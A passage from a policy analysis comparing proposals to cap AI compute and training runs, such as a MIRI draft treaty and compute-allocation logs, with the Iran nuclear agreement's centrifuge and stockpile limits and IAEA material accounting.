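The most detailed alternative is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

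The United States and China would lead the coalition and form the first Executive Council, with a technical body to coordinate the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the two enforced the pause globally. So the draft also provides for export controls and sanctions against countries that stay outside. If these failed, Article XII would allow limited cyber and military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

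The central limit applies to training runs. The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. This output limit restricts how much computation goes into any one model but not how many models a developer trains, so the Iranian limit it most resembles is the 3.67% ceiling on enrichment.

To enforce such a limit, governments need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, whistleblowers, inspections and power monitoring, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an older NVIDIA chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.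 Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because AI also improves through better algorithms, which a limit on computation alone would not stop. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, and a single invention can bring a much larger drop. Governments would check compliance mainly through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. The Iran agreement also restricted research, though more mildly, by limiting tests of newer centrifuges.

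The draft's design gives several reasons for limiting computation instead of power. One is that Scher and colleagues want people to keep using today's AI and developing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. A megawatt limit cannot distinguish between uses of AI. A data center that answers customers' questions may draw as much power as one that trains a new model, so a cap tight enough to prevent the training could also stop the service to customers.

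Chips are also easier to track than electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, while Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Electricity comes from thousands of places, and every industry uses it.

A limit on additional gigawatts would leave existing chips where they are, while Scher and colleagues want governments to find and monitor them. They argue that even if new chips soon greatly outnumber the old ones, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

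Even so, the draft lets countries keep chips, and Scher and colleagues discuss the short breakout time that results. A country that abandoned the agreement could quickly turn its chips to a prohibited training run, leaving others little time to stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the looser version to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they count on strong verification and a will to enforce the rules to offset the added risk. The Iran negotiators made the same compromise when they let Iran store its surplus centrifuges.

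They also acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and create powers that a government could abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a similar caution. Its writers say they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration.

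*The Closing Window* (2026) presents a more modest version, which aims to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI in case they later decide they must. The plan builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues, with a ban on training runs above a threshold, a requirement to keep large clusters in monitored data centers, and chip tracking. If a developer had already created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor what people run, not only what they train, including on small clusters.

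Some proposals move further from hardware and try to limit what developers do. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They would have broad physical access and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips. They could then enforce limits that can't be expressed in megawatts or FLOP, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, or controls on which skills a developer adds to a model after its main training. Chip makers would hand over production and sales records so that inspectors could look for hidden projects, with satellite images and electricity use as an extra check.

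Inspections would mean giving up some secrecy. Sastry and colleagues, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe this as a general difficulty of arms control, where inspections have to be thorough enough to catch cheating without giving away other secrets, which is hardest when trust is low and competition is high. The AI Frontiers commentary responds that foreign states can already steal most of what AI companies know. That may be true, but a government would still have to agree openly to disclosures it now tries to prevent.

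Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also begins with people inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, he wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Training would continue throughout. Amodei wants to limit how fast models become more capable, whatever equipment they run on, and he hopes that an extra year or two would be enough for researchers to make them much safer.

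### Rejecting the model

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose every kind of limit agreed between rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, they accuse both the US and Chinese governments of making a "category error" in their July 2025 statements on AI by treating it as a class of weapons that arms controllers can count and cap. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and arms control was not designed for competition between states over its industrial inputs, such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy.

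An inspector at an enrichment plant can take a sample and measure its share of uranium-235, and a result near 90% is hard to explain away. Inspectors can't take such a sample from a data center. Dodge and Hochberg observe that one model can help with legal work, a phishing campaign and protein design on the same day without changing the inventory an inspector would see. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work on GPU-hours, model weights, engineering talent or electricity generation.

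The authors say that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the paper containing these passages, and that its ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of them. The authors then edited the text. This doesn't affect whether the argument is right, but it is a reason not to treat the passages as the product of long research into verification.

Much of the rest of their case is about compliance. They expect American law to hold American companies to a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies ignore it. China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader. They draw the same lesson from Soviet violations during the Cold War and from the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany openly broke because other governments lacked the will to act. A treaty can also keep a country that obeys it from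 learning about the restricted weapons while a country that cheats keeps learning.

Dodge and Hochberg infer from the nuclear precedent that a multilateral body meant to control a technology can end up spreading it. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program to share nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use under what became the IAEA. Some of the technology and some of the people it trained went into weapons programs.

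Dodge and Hochberg want to limit computing power only in rival countries. The United States and its allies would deny chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while building as fast as possible at home. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of these supplies will last another five to ten years. They admit that enforcement currently has gaps. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They want stricter policing of export controls, which do not require the rival's consent, and they rule out limits that both sides promise to respect.

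The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is more willing to talk. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it welcomes discussions with Beijing, crisis hotlines and voluntary norms, but warns against signing enforceable limits. It cites two treaties that failed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of five powers and seemed to work for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew in 1934 and built the ships it wanted, after the other powers had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

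R Street thinks AI is open to both kinds of failure and has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Inspectors might count a model's parameters, but that number is a poor guide to what the model can do. The megawatt is perhaps the closest equivalent to the ton, since outsiders can measure it. But a battleship's tonnage limited its guns and armor fairly closely, whereas in the Rubin example the computation from one megawatt varied more than eightfold with the number format alone.

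R Street also worries that the talks might accidentally lead to binding limits, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side and finance officials like to bring home verifiable commitments from a summit. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, doesn't expect a treaty from the talks either, but it wants the two governments to start discussing steps to slow AI development, a discussion R Street wants to avoid.

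The naval treaty does resemble a US–China cap more closely than the Iran agreement does in one important way. The Iran agreement limited Iran's enrichment but not that of the six powers on the other side. A US–China cap would bind the two strongest competitors, so each would want to know how it would affect the gap between them.

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to gain, but commentators in China expect the opposite. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. In Huxiu's *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力 背后是资本、安全与竞争的三重博弈* (2026), Li Yuhua notes that Amodei compares a speed limit for AI to the US–Soviet talks on strategic arms. Li expects that if a joint slowdown relied on model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, American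 industry standards would become the international rules and make it harder for China to catch up.

Both sides could be right, depending on how the limit is set. Letting two countries each add the same number of gigawatts would preserve the lead of whichever has more today, while giving them the same ceiling on total power would let the other catch up. The naval powers had the same problem in 1922 and settled it with a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan.

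Scholars who doubt the nuclear comparison do not always reject limits. In a 2023 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ian Stewart points out that nuclear governance took decades to develop. Governments built it in response to international crises, and the result was a patchwork. If that is how such regimes come about, people who want to limit AI before a crisis cannot simply copy the nuclear regime. Sastry and colleagues, who discuss Stewart's article, accept the history but conclude, more hopefully, that governments should act earlier this time, before developers make the weights of dangerous models widely available.

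### Where the views divide

One disagreement is whether limiting the machines is enough. Wenger thinks it is, because he expects the next advances to need huge amounts of new capacity. Scher and colleagues fear what developers could do with the chips they already have, so they would limit training runs and monitor how people use the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten review proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre that combine the two approaches, as the Iran agreement did. Each proposal limits training in FLOP and computing speed in FLOP/s. Dodge and Hochberg would trust neither approach, because they consider it almost impossible to verify anything inside an adversary's regime.

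A cap in megawatts, unlike the Iran agreement's limit on IR-1 centrifuges, would let an owner replace old machines with better ones. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review any threshold at least once a year. They suggest that controls on computing power may affect when and to whom a capability becomes available more than whether it does. That might satisfy Wenger, who wants a delay, but it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that can last for decades and would restrict research to achieve it.

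The smaller a dangerous project can be, the harder a violation would be to detect. A data center drawing a gigawatt would be hard to hide. But Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster that size draws only about 16 kW, using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one kilowatt per chip. To find projects that small, inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants. The records are incomplete. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. R Street has a more basic doubt, because it thinks a research program that broke a treaty would look just like one that complied.

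There is also no agreed way to choose the number for an AI limit. The Iran negotiators could work back from a one-year breakout time because they knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Wenger doesn't propose a specific number of gigawatts. In the four proposals that limit training, the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. People who already doubt that AI has a unit worth counting will probably see the wide range of limits as confirmation.

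The final disagreement is about how long any limit would last. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay, saying America had to stay ahead of China. Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit with China may be unachievable. The AI Frontiers commentary cites a more hopeful example from the end of the Cold War, when American and Russian inspectors began counting warheads at each other's bases and continued for more than two decades.

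Even a limit that both governments wanted might weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. If computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. Deterring a breakout then takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs either country more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If the two countries also carry out matched safety research that each can verify, cooperation lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

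These figures depend on the assumptions of one example, but they give a reason to combine a power cap with a limit on training. If the cap slowed the growth of computing capacity, the time to respond would shrink more slowly. Even 31.8 months is much shorter than the ten years for which Iran agreed to limit itself to 5,060 centrifuges, or the halt that Scher and colleagues want.

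## Does a capacity limit work without an account of output?

A cap on gigawatts, of the kind Wenger proposes, would limit the machines a country can install but not what developers make with them. Ordinary nuclear inspection does almost the opposite, because a state's safeguards agreement with the IAEA lets it build as much enrichment capacity as it likes, so long as it declares its uranium and lets inspectors check the declaration. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed, Product* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) treats 3 million SWU a year as typical of large new plants. Under safeguards alone, one such plant could do nearly 600 times as much enrichment as the Iran agreement allowed at Natanz.

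### Accounting for uranium

The main check is a sum. A plant operator keeps records of every cylinder of uranium that arrives, leaves or sits in store, and once a year takes stock of the whole plant. Inspectors then calculate

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

where PB is the uranium in the plant at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is what the stocktaking found at the end. MUF, the material unaccounted for, should be zero apart from measurement error, because uranium doesn't vanish. Inspectors do the sum for all the uranium and again for the uranium-235 alone.

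The IAEA's significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below 20% enrichment and 25 kg for high enriched uranium. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis et al., 2009) explains that inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a year, or within a month if the uranium is highly enriched. If the amount of unaccounted-for material approaches 75 kg, inspectors may re-verify cylinders and look for uranium stuck in pipes and traps. If the amount stays that high, the IAEA can report the discrepancy to its Board of Governors.

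At a large plant, measurement error alone can come close to 75 kg. According to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA expects an operator's instruments to be accurate to 0.2%. For a plant of 3 million SWU, that error amounts to about 0.7 of a significant quantity in a year's product. The IAEA sets its alarm threshold at three times the error to avoid accusing honest operators. A loss equal to that threshold, about 140 kg of uranium-235, would set off the alarm only half the time.

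Inspectors therefore check the plant as well as its accounting records. Before any uranium arrives, the state has to tell the IAEA the plant's purpose, layout and nominal capacity. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, inspectors visit during construction, walk through the plant with the building plans and may check the equipment's maximum capacity.

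The cascade halls were harder to open to inspectors, because governments and companies wanted to keep their centrifuge designs secret. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and others reached a compromise with the IAEA in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project of the early 1980s. Putting it into effect took a while. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA negotiator recalls still working on it in 1985.

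The compromise gives inspectors a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls each year. Durst and colleagues say the usual number is 4 to 14, and that inspectors normally ask to be inside within two hours of giving notice. Inspectors compare the pipework with reference photographs, which stay at the plant under joint seal. They look for undeclared feed or withdrawal points and for cascades connected in series. They can also test the pipes for highly enriched uranium and wipe surfaces for traces of it. Most operators and governments don't allow surveillance cameras in the halls.

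### Why inspectors need to know the capacity

A material balance covers only declared uranium. If an operator fed a plant with undeclared uranium and removed the product, MUF would still be zero. Boyer and colleagues point out that the approach the Hexapartite project recommended in 1983 did not address this possibility.

Knowing a plant's capacity gives inspectors a reason to question declared output that they would otherwise lack. At some plants, according to the IAEA, inspectors draw up an additional balance in separative work units (SWU), comparing the work the declared production required with what the plant could have done. Suppose a plant with a capacity of 5,060 SWU a year declares 600 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%. At 4.7 SWU per kilogram, that accounts for 2,820 SWU. Either many of the machines were idle or broken, or the other 2,240 SWU went into something else, which could be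 another 477 kg at the same enrichment.

This check becomes less sensitive as plants grow. One percent of 3 million SWU is 30,000 SWU, enough to enrich natural uranium into five or six significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and an inspector could easily misjudge a large plant's capacity by more than one percent. So the IAEA also relies on surprise inspections. Under a "mailbox" scheme, which it tried out at a German plant, the operator reports each change in the inventory within a day or so and cannot withdraw the report. The operator then keeps the cylinder in a set place for a set time, in case an inspector arrives and selects it.

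Inspectors of ordinary enrichment plants need to know capacity only to judge whether the account of output is complete. Under a megawatt cap, inspectors of AI data centers would know the capacity but have no account of output to compare it with.

### Why Iran had both limits

The usual detection goal of 75 kg of uranium-235 would have been too coarse for Iran. At 1 SWU per machine, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could make about 1,077 kg of 3.67% uranium a year, containing 40 kg of uranium-235. An inspector working to the usual goal could in theory have missed a whole year's production. The 300 kg stockpile cap allowed Iran only 7.5 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of that goal.

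The permitted machines could fill that stockpile in a little over two months. Making the 203 kg of uranium in it takes 203 × 4.7 = 954 SWU, which is 0.19 years of work at 5,060 SWU a year. After that, Iran could keep its centrifuges running only by selling or diluting the surplus, as *Annex I* required. The surplus would be roughly 1.6 tonnes of gas a year, and diluting it would undo the separative work.

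Suppose the negotiators had limited Iran's centrifuges but not its stockpile. In the earlier breakout calculation, Iran spent the first 8.9 months building its stock up to the 1,000 kg needed for a bomb. Without the stockpile cap, Iran could have built up that stock under inspection without violating the agreement. Nine months after the agreement took effect, the remaining enrichment would have taken only 2.4 months.

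Capping the stockpile alone would have been almost as weak. In May 2015 Iran had 18,130 IR-1s installed at its two plants. If all of them could run at 1 SWU a year, they could go from the permitted stockpile to a bomb's worth in 3.1 months:

| Limits in force | Centrifuges | 3.67% uranium in stock | Months of enrichment for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5,060 | 203 kg | 11.3 |
| Machines only, after nine months | 5,060 | 1,000 kg | 2.4 |
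| Stockpile only | 18,130 | 203 kg | 3.1 |
| Neither | 18,130 | 1,000 kg | 0.7 |

These figures leave out the weeks of re-piping, which matter more when enrichment takes less time. Even so, either limit alone would have secured less than half of the year that Washington wanted.

Research centrifuges raised a different problem, because Iran wanted to test its newer models with uranium, and such tests produce enriched uranium even if nobody wants it. From about eight and a half years into the deal, Iran could test up to 30 IR-6s together. At 6 to 10 SWU each, they could make 38 to 64 kg of 3.67% uranium a year, a useful addition to a stockpile of 203 kg.

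Paragraph 39 addressed this by requiring Iran, for ten years, to recombine the enriched and depleted streams from its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades. The pipework was welded so that nobody could draw off either stream, and the IAEA checked the arrangement. The machines do separative work, but mixing the product and tails restores the original feed. Engineers can therefore run a cascade for months and learn about the machines without accumulating any enriched uranium.

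A stockpile cap also needs rules about what counts. Some uranium stays in a fuel plant's equipment as residue. The Joint Commission, where the parties settled such questions, decided that residue in Iran's uranium powder plant would not count if it was unrecoverable. To show that it was, Iran had to run depleted uranium through the equipment while the IAEA verified the process. Iran also had to go 15 years without any facility capable of recovering the residue. Although inspectors can weigh uranium, deciding whether to count a small residue still required all these steps.

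### What inspectors could count in AI

A data center's output is harder to measure than an enrichment plant's, because models and answers have no obvious unit. Inspectors could try to account for the work by metering electricity, logging the hours each chip spends on each job, or having developers declare their training runs.

An electricity meter is the simplest way to estimate a data center's output. Inspectors could read it without seeing any code, and a year's total gives a rough upper bound on the computation. The bound is rough because the number format alone can change the amount of computation done with the same electricity more than eightfold. The reading also doesn't show what the computation was for. The equivalent at Natanz would be reading the plant's electricity bill without checking the contents of any cylinder.

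An electricity meter is especially poor at showing individual training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. A one-gigawatt site performing 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year would reach that limit in under ten minutes, so no one could identify such a run from the site's annual electricity use.

Declared training runs come closer to what a treaty of that kind would limit, since the developer states the FLOP used to train each model. But inspectors who check only declared runs would be like the early Hexapartite inspectors, who checked only declared uranium. A list of training runs also leaves out much of what a developer's chips do, such as running small experiments, generating data and running AI agents that write code.

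Logged chip-hours would account for all of a site's computing capacity. A chip that spends an hour on one job cannot spend the same hour on another, so the logged hours have to add up to the site's total. A site with 250 chips has 250 × 8,760 = 2.19 million chip-hours in a year. Once inspectors have counted the chips, every hour should appear in the log as work or idle time. This is close to the separative work (SWU) balance at an enrichment plant, which also needs a capacity figure to check the reported total against. The electricity meter then provides a cross-check, because a site that reports idle chips should not be drawing full power.

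### The Dean and Larsen scheme

The most concrete design for such a log is in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want AI companies to slow down by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable. For that, outsiders need a believable account of how the companies use their computing power.

Each company would keep a database of every job on its chips. Each entry would record how many GPU-hours the job took, on what type of chip, when, and who or what started it. Entries for research jobs would also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs the research job launched. Entries for jobs that run a finished model would include the model's name, the amount of text it processed and whether the results are used in training. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert all the hours into a common unit, such as the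 equivalent number of hours on an H100.

The company then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also helps make them safe. It includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and the company's own use of its models for those purposes. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category crisply, but they don't think the exact line matters much as long as a company can't make large gains in capability through work that falls outside it.

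Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, picked at random, weighted by the computing they used. An independent auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the report in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53. They want it to move as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

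In the paper's worked example, a company uses 66% of its computing for capabilities work before the slowdown and 20% after it, while the share serving customers rises to 51%. The company could draw the same number of megawatts in both cases. Someone who monitored only power would miss the 70% cut in capabilities work, which the slowdown is meant to restrain, or a reversal of that cut.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of the account is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, even with those incentives. This is an estimate for a system nobody has yet run, and in the version on their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail.

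Whether 6% is good enough depends on the limit. The proposed cap on capabilities work is 15% of a company's computing, which by the proposal's rough estimate would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI) by a year. If the 6% refers to all of the company's computing, a company that reports 15% might actually be using 21%, a serious overshoot but still far below 66%.

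The same error would make a ban on individual training runs very hard to enforce. Six percent of a year's computation at a one-gigawatt site is 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 3,300 runs at the 10^24 threshold of Scher and colleagues, or three runs at 10^27, the highest threshold among the recent proposals. Accounting at enrichment plants is about thirty times as precise, and Boyer and colleagues still thought it was not precise enough for the largest plants.

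In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives auditors two tasks similar to those of nuclear inspectors. They have to check that the computing they can see is allocated as the company says, and that no other computing is hidden from them. He thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both checks, unless it is as extreme as switching off the chips.

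That exception matters for a power cap, because a cap of zero would need no account of output. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who reviewed the research for *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks the technical tools are not ready yet. He thinks a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centers start up again. If he is right, a power cap could work for now as an emergency stop, but a cap that let most data centers keep running would do little to limit what they produced.

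### Copies and the missing mass balance

Even a perfect log would account only for chip time, so it could not reveal the theft of a trained model the way a material balance reveals the theft of uranium. In the MUF equation, any uranium that leaves the plant reduces PE, the closing stock. A declared removal also adds to Y, which keeps the equation balanced, but a theft does not, so the missing uranium shows up as MUF. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the closing stock is unchanged and MUF is zero however many copies are made.

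Uranium inspectors can correct a mistake later, because a cylinder they misjudged will still be there, or be noticeably missing, at the annual stocktaking. After a prohibited training run, the computing hours can't be inspected, and the result may fit on a few drives. To account for AI output, inspectors therefore have to detect the work as it happens or rely on records that the developer can't alter afterwards, which makes logs more important for AI than for uranium.

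The remedies for a surplus don't carry over either. Iran could get rid of excess enriched uranium by selling it abroad or diluting it. A developer that hands over a model can keep a copy, and nobody has a way to dilute it. The developer could delete the model, but inspectors would have to take the developer's word that no copy remained.

Inspectors can still limit the use of a copied model, because it needs chips to run on. The Dean and Larsen log records which model each job is running, so auditors could notice a prohibited model running on monitored chips without knowing how many copies existed. The log would not help with copies running on chips outside the system.

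Remixing has a partial counterpart in AI. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, and one way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing on running models. The chips would keep serving customers without producing a new model. But answers to customers can become training data, and in Dean and Larsen's example 2% of the company's computing serves customers in ways that feed back into training. Keeping customer service separate from training would depend on the log being accurate, whereas in Iran welded pipes kept the product and tails from leaving the loop.

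### Existing models as feed

Enriched uranium shortens breakout because much of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium has already been done, nearly two thirds of it at 3.67%. An existing AI model can also give a developer a head start, though how much it helps depends on what the developer wants to make.

If each generation of AI model takes ten times the computation of the last, the existing model represents at most a tenth of the work needed to build a larger one. With uranium, the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. But if the goal is to add one dangerous skill to an existing model, the original training may be nearly all of the work, which makes that model more like uranium enriched to 60% than to 3.67%. A power cap could therefore slow the development of a larger model considerably while barely delaying the addition of a dangerous skill.

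A model can also help with the research that leads to its successor, and FLOP don't measure that contribution well. Lifland worries about a "software overhang", in which an agreement delays only the big training runs while researchers keep finding better methods and the unused improvements pile up. Once the runs resume, progress could come in a burst, and others might steal the methods before then. Iran would have been in much the same position if its centrifuges had been capped but its stockpile had been free to grow, since permitted work would have steadily reduced the forbidden work left to do.

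Some of the proposed remedies also resemble the Iranian pair of limits. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on the share of computing that goes into capabilities research with a rule about which models may help with that research. Under a six-month lag, for example, a company could use only models at least six months old, or ones no more capable than those. Under a freeze, it could use no model above a fixed level of capability. elifland and romeo rate the cap as about as good as the lag or freeze, or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would have both, the cap for its immediate effect and the lag or freeze for the longer term.

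That would limit the machines and the feed together, as the Iran agreement did. But Iran's permitted uranium was a fifth of what one bomb would need and could be used only once, while a permitted model can help any number of projects at the same time and is still available afterwards. Under a lag, the limit would also rise each month as a newer model became old enough to use. Iran's stockpile cap was to stay at 300 kg for 15 years, so a freeze would be a closer equivalent.

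## How the Iran agreement adjusted its limits for better centrifuges

Capping the number of centrifuges limits enrichment only if the centrifuges stay the same. If Iran had been free to replace its 5,060 IR-1s one for one with IR-6s, its capacity would have grown about fivefold. For the first ten years, the agreement kept better machines out of production. For the next three years, it let Iran install them, but the more capacity each machine had, the fewer Iran could install.

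### What each model can do

A centrifuge's theoretical output depends on its dimensions and speed. Engineers usually measure a lower output when they run one alone or in a small group. The output per machine drops again in a production cascade of about 160 machines.

| Model | Claimed by Iran (SWU per year) | Theoretical | Alone or in a small cascade | In a full cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 2–3 | 2.5 | – | 0.5–1.0 |
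| IR-2m | 4–6 | about 4.6 | between the two | 3.7 |
| IR-4 | 6 | about 4.8 | between the two | 3.3–3.8 |
| IR-6 | 10 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.25–6.5 (estimates) |
| IR-8 | 20–24 | 16.2 | – | 13 (estimate) |

*Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) collects Iran's claims. The theoretical value for the IR-1 comes from a model in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008). Most of the other figures come from the Institute for Science and International Security, which got them in 2016 from officials who knew the machines. The institute put cascade output at about 80% of the theoretical value, and the theoretical figures above for the IR-2m and IR-4 are worked back from cascade output using that ratio. The lower cascade figures for the IR-4 and IR-6 come from the institute's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021).

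Some of the gap between Iran's claims and the other columns probably comes from a difference in units. Iran Watch thinks Iranian officials may be using the hexafluoride unit. Dividing by 1.47 converts the claimed 10 for the IR-6 to 6.8, which matches the single-machine figure, and the claimed 24 for the IR-8 to 16.3, which almost exactly matches the theoretical figure.

The cascade estimates for the newest machines may still be too high. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development*, found that Iran's IR-6s achieved about half their theoretical output and two thirds of what the analysts had expected in a production cascade. On the 2016 figures, that is a little over 4 SWU, not much better than an IR-2m. The IR-8's cascade output of 13 SWU is a guess, because the machine had never enriched uranium when the agreement took effect.

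Engineers can raise a centrifuge's output by making the rotor longer or spinning it faster. In the theory Glaser sets out, the maximum output is proportional to the rotor's length and to the fourth power of its speed. In very fast machines, it rises only with about the square of the speed, because the gas crowds against the wall and leaves the middle of the rotor nearly empty. Even then, 10% more speed gives about 21% more output. Aluminum rotors like the IR-1's can't go much beyond 350 meters per second at the rim, while carbon fiber rotors can reach 600 or more. Iran switched to carbon fiber, but the institute concludes in its survey that Iran's gains after the IR-1 came mostly from longer rotors, and that Iran had trouble running them at the speeds the material allows.

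### Keeping better machines out of production

Paragraphs 32 to 43 of the agreement's annex, as the UN Security Council reproduced it, set out which newer centrifuge models Iran could test and how many at a time. Iran's long-term enrichment plan added some of the timing.

| Model | Tests with uranium, years 1–10 |
|---|---|
| IR-2m, IR-6s, IR-7 | None |
| IR-4 | One machine, and one cascade of up to 10 |
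| IR-5 | One machine |
| IR-6 | Single machines, then cascades of roughly 10 and roughly 20; up to 30 for the last year and a half |
| IR-8 | One machine, then 3, roughly 10 and roughly 20; up to 30 for the last year and a half |

Iran could also spin as many as two single machines of each type, without uranium, to see whether they held together. It could design new types on a computer, but it needed the Joint Commission's approval to build a prototype within the ten years.

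When the talks ended, the pilot plant at Natanz had two full research cascades, one with 164 IR-2ms and one with 164 IR-4s. Iran had to take both apart and store the machines. It also had to refit the plant's research lines with pipework for single machines and small and intermediate cascades. Iran left one old IR-1 cascade in place but removed its rotors and injected epoxy resin into its pipes. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had done all of this by 16 January 2016.

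The plan made testing slow. Iran would spend about four years on each of the two sizes of IR-6 cascade. It would test the IR-8 mechanically for a year, then spend nearly two years on each of the four group sizes. Iran seems to have kept to the start of that schedule, since Voûte and Lincy report that it first put uranium into an IR-8 in January 2017.

The Institute for Science and International Security thinks these limits achieved little. It considers the move from a single machine to a small cascade the critical step, and the agreement let Iran take that step with the IR-6 from the first year. From November 2019, when Iran was no longer observing the limits, it installed seven types of centrifuge that were not in its plan. The institute infers that design work had continued out of sight, and that only a complete halt or moratorium would truly limit research.

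That inference about design work is reasonable, but the IR-6 suggests that the limits on the number of centrifuges had some effect. According to Voûte and Lincy, Iran first ran the model in a larger cascade, of 72 machines, in early 2020. Two years later it was still performing far below expectations. Albright and Burkhard attribute this to the design or to poor components, and engineers might have found either problem sooner if they had been able to test 164 machines. The restrictions probably delayed what Iran could learn from large cascades much more than what it could learn from design work.

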